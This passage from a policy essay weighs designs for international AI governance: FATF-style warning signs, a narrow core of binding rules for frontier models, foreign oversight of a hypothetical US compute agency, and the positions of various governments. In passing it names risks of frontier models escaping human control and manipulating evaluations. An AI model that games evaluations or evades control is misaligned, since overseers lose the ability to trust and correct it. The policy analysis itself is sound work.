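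*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) also draws on the FATF's experience. Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige developers to slow down before a model becomes dangerous. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and an unusual increase in chip use. Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, but aims to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that compliance is the better choice.

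### A small set of binding rules

The more an international body regulates, the more reasons governments have to stay out. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, therefore proposes making only a narrow core of rules binding. These rules would cover frontier models that escape human control and people who use advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. Outside that core, countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports. They would keep full control of everything else, such as rules on content, data and industrial policy.

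The model for this is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra requirements for a small group of banks whose collapse would endanger the whole system, without harmonising all banking rules. They identified those banks using both numerical measures and judgement. Stauffacher takes the same approach to AI, using a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations together with capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold regularly.

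The choice within that range could greatly affect how many companies the binding rules cover. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days but would take 289 days to reach 10²⁷. A developer would need about 320,000 chips to pass the higher figure in 90 days. At the upper end, the rules might apply to only a handful of companies, which would make them easier to negotiate, but they would not cover dangerous models that developers had trained more efficiently.

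Stauffacher doubts that poorer countries would accept even this core without something in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them help with peaceful technology, and many feel they never received enough of it. An AI agreement would therefore need to include funded access from the start, including shared regional computing centres.

Foreign governments would also have to know whether an American developer was obeying the core rules. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that rules can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Supervision across borders depends partly on who receives the audit. If an American auditor examined an American agency and reported only to the Commerce Department, Brazil, for example, would learn nothing from it.

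### Two American bodies, one with machines

Two hypothetical bodies are registered in Delaware. The first writes safety standards for frontier models, much as the companies' planned standards authority would. The second holds a million AI chips in the United States, rents computing time to users in thirty countries, and can issue suspension orders to anyone who runs a model on its machines.

If the first body publishes a weak standard, France can write a stricter one and refuse to adopt the American text, as the EU threatened to do with accounting rules. French regulators would want a say in who runs the body, a chance to comment on drafts, and funding that no single government could cut off. The IFRS model provides roughly this. France would not need to inspect the body's offices. A veto for every country would make standards very hard to update.

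This changes if the first body also tests models and a failed test keeps a model off the market. A French developer could then lose its American business because of a mistaken result, so it would need a way to appeal to someone outside the body. Its government would still not need to see other companies' secrets.

The second body is different because its users cannot ignore its decisions. If it switches off a model that a Brazilian hospital uses, the hospital loses the model regardless of Brazilian law. Other countries would therefore need powers that no central bank has over SWIFT.

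Other countries would have to inspect the machines, because the agency could otherwise run a secret project for its home country. If its records accounted for only 90,000 of the 100,000 chips in one building, the other 10,000 could in 90 days complete a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Foreign inspectors would need to count the chips and compare the electricity use with the list of computing jobs. They would not need to copy any model weights, which should reassure developers, but they would need US visas and permission to enter at short notice.

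A foreign veto over the first emergency stop would be dangerous, since a model could spread while governments negotiated. Foreign members would have better reason to want a veto over later decisions, such as restarting a suspended model, cutting off a whole country or giving a model's weights to an army. They would also need a way to demand a stop themselves. If Britain's AI Security Institute found that a model on the agency's machines was helping someone build a weapon, the British government should not have to persuade the US government before the model could be stopped.

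Foreign users would need a quick way to appeal a suspension. The Olympic arbitration panel is a better example to follow than an ordinary court, because a hospital that won its case after six months would already have had to replace the AI model. Arbitrators from several countries could be on call to decide within a day whether a suspension should continue for a particular user. The agency would have to show them its evidence.

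| Foreign power | Body that only writes standards | Body that holds compute and can suspend models |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Approve the trustees | Seats on the board, with no majority for the home state |
| Inspection | Not needed, as drafts and reasons are public | Regular access to machines, job records and orders |
| Veto | Not needed, as countries can refuse a standard | Over restarts, cutting off a country and release of weights |
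| Demand for a stop | Not needed | For a group of members, with evidence |
| Appeal | Only if its tests decide who may sell a model | Within a day, to arbitrators outside the home state |
| Protection from the home state | Useful, mainly for funding | Essential, in law and through machines abroad |

The goal in the last row is the hardest to achieve. Suppose the US government ordered the agency to cut off every user in Brazil during a trade dispute. With supervision like SWIFT's, Brazil might hear about the order early but could not stop it. A mixed board like WADA's could refuse to obey, but American judges could enforce the order against the staff. Regulators who approved the trustees could next time choose people more willing to refuse such orders. Reviewers like the FATF's could give the United States a lower rating, perhaps a year later.

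Brazil would need a treaty or an act of Congress that exempted the agency from such orders. Congress could still end the exemption later, because within the United States a new act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. Keeping machines in other countries would protect Brazil better, as SWIFT's Swiss centre did for European data. If 400,000 of the million chips were in Norway and Japan, the agency could move the Brazilian hospital's work there, though the United States might still impose a ban on the agency's software suppliers.

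Sites abroad have risks of their own. Stauffacher reports that attacks hit large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the centres supplied computing power for one side's military operations. The failures disrupted banks, transport and payments in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. An agency that served both hospitals and armies could expose its civilian users to similar disruption.

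The agency's funding would also be vulnerable. If members paid in proportion to their share of the world's AI compute, the United States would owe about 72 per cent and could close the agency by withholding its dues. The UN caps any country's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent. The same cap would let a compute agency survive if the United States stopped paying, but the other members would have to cover 78 per cent of the budget even in years when the United States paid.

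### Which governments might take part

Support for the call that Stubb and Støre launched on 21 September has since grown to more than 30 countries, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give every region access to trusted evaluation.

Of the five suppliers that Trager names, Germany and the Netherlands signed at the launch, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. Hindustan Times noted at the time that Britain and France were also missing, and India did not sign either. A certification scheme that began with the original signatories would control the most advanced chip-printing machines but not the factories that make the chips.

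The signatories can also control access to their own markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit only models that have passed agreed tests and audits. A government can set this rule under its own law, without anyone's permission. The rule protects buyers in that country, but it gives the government no say over a model that an American company uses only internally.

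Governments also disagree about the legal form. According to Regroup Playbook, at the UN General Assembly in September Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, and Britain a set of global principles. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the more basic problem is that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

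Britain has since offered some of this. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would require that people can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI benefits the public. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries.

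The compact leaves open who would step in if a developer or its government refused. It is also some way off, with the Manchester summit set for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long.

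The United States belongs to the G20, so it would have to agree. Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials are to use international standards bodies to promote innovation and resist authoritarian influence, which leaves room for common technical standards. But the United States opposes anything stronger. At the UN Security Council this autumn, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

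China's official position is friendlier to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, supports a central role for the UN and common safety standards. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Lee writes in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that China's newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 emphasises safe and controllable AI. But Chatham House thinks China could not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. China might more easily accept an agency that only counted chips and checked job records, though it would probably want the same access to American sites.

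After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to a smaller step, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, with a dialogue planned for November. The Indian Express also explains that Chinese participation matters to other countries because businesses across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese models with downloadable weights. Even perfect foreign supervision of an American agency would not cover those models.

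### Standards have more support than shared machines

A government can support common standards without wanting to put any chips under common control. Neither the September call nor the four parts of the Manchester Compact mention pooled computing power. Some of the same governments cooperate on computing power, but for other reasons.

According to AI Governance Tracker, Canada and Finland, which both signed the call, had already agreed in April to expand AI computing capacity and explore joint work on frontier models. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) describes this as cooperation between like-minded partners. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compares computing power to emergency stocks of essential goods. She argues that Europe should know who controls it and what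 happens if Europe loses access, and that this has nothing to do with a race for frontier AI.

| Government or group | Common standards | Pooled compute |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September call | Yes, with verification and perhaps a new institution | Not mentioned |
| Britain | Yes, through the Manchester Compact | Not mentioned |
| Canada and Finland | Yes, as signatories | Cooperation to gain capacity |
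| United States | Technical standards, mostly voluntary | Rejects centralised international control |
| China | Yes, with a central role for the UN | Supports wider access; resists outside access to weights |

Like the Canadian and Finnish plans, Stauffacher's regional computing centres are meant to give countries access to machines they could not afford alone. A government that joins such a centre gains that access and can leave if it dislikes the rules. Joining an agency that could suspend any model on its machines would mean giving up some control, and the United States would give up the most. A data centre built jointly by Canada and Finland would not give either country a say over a model that runs in Texas.
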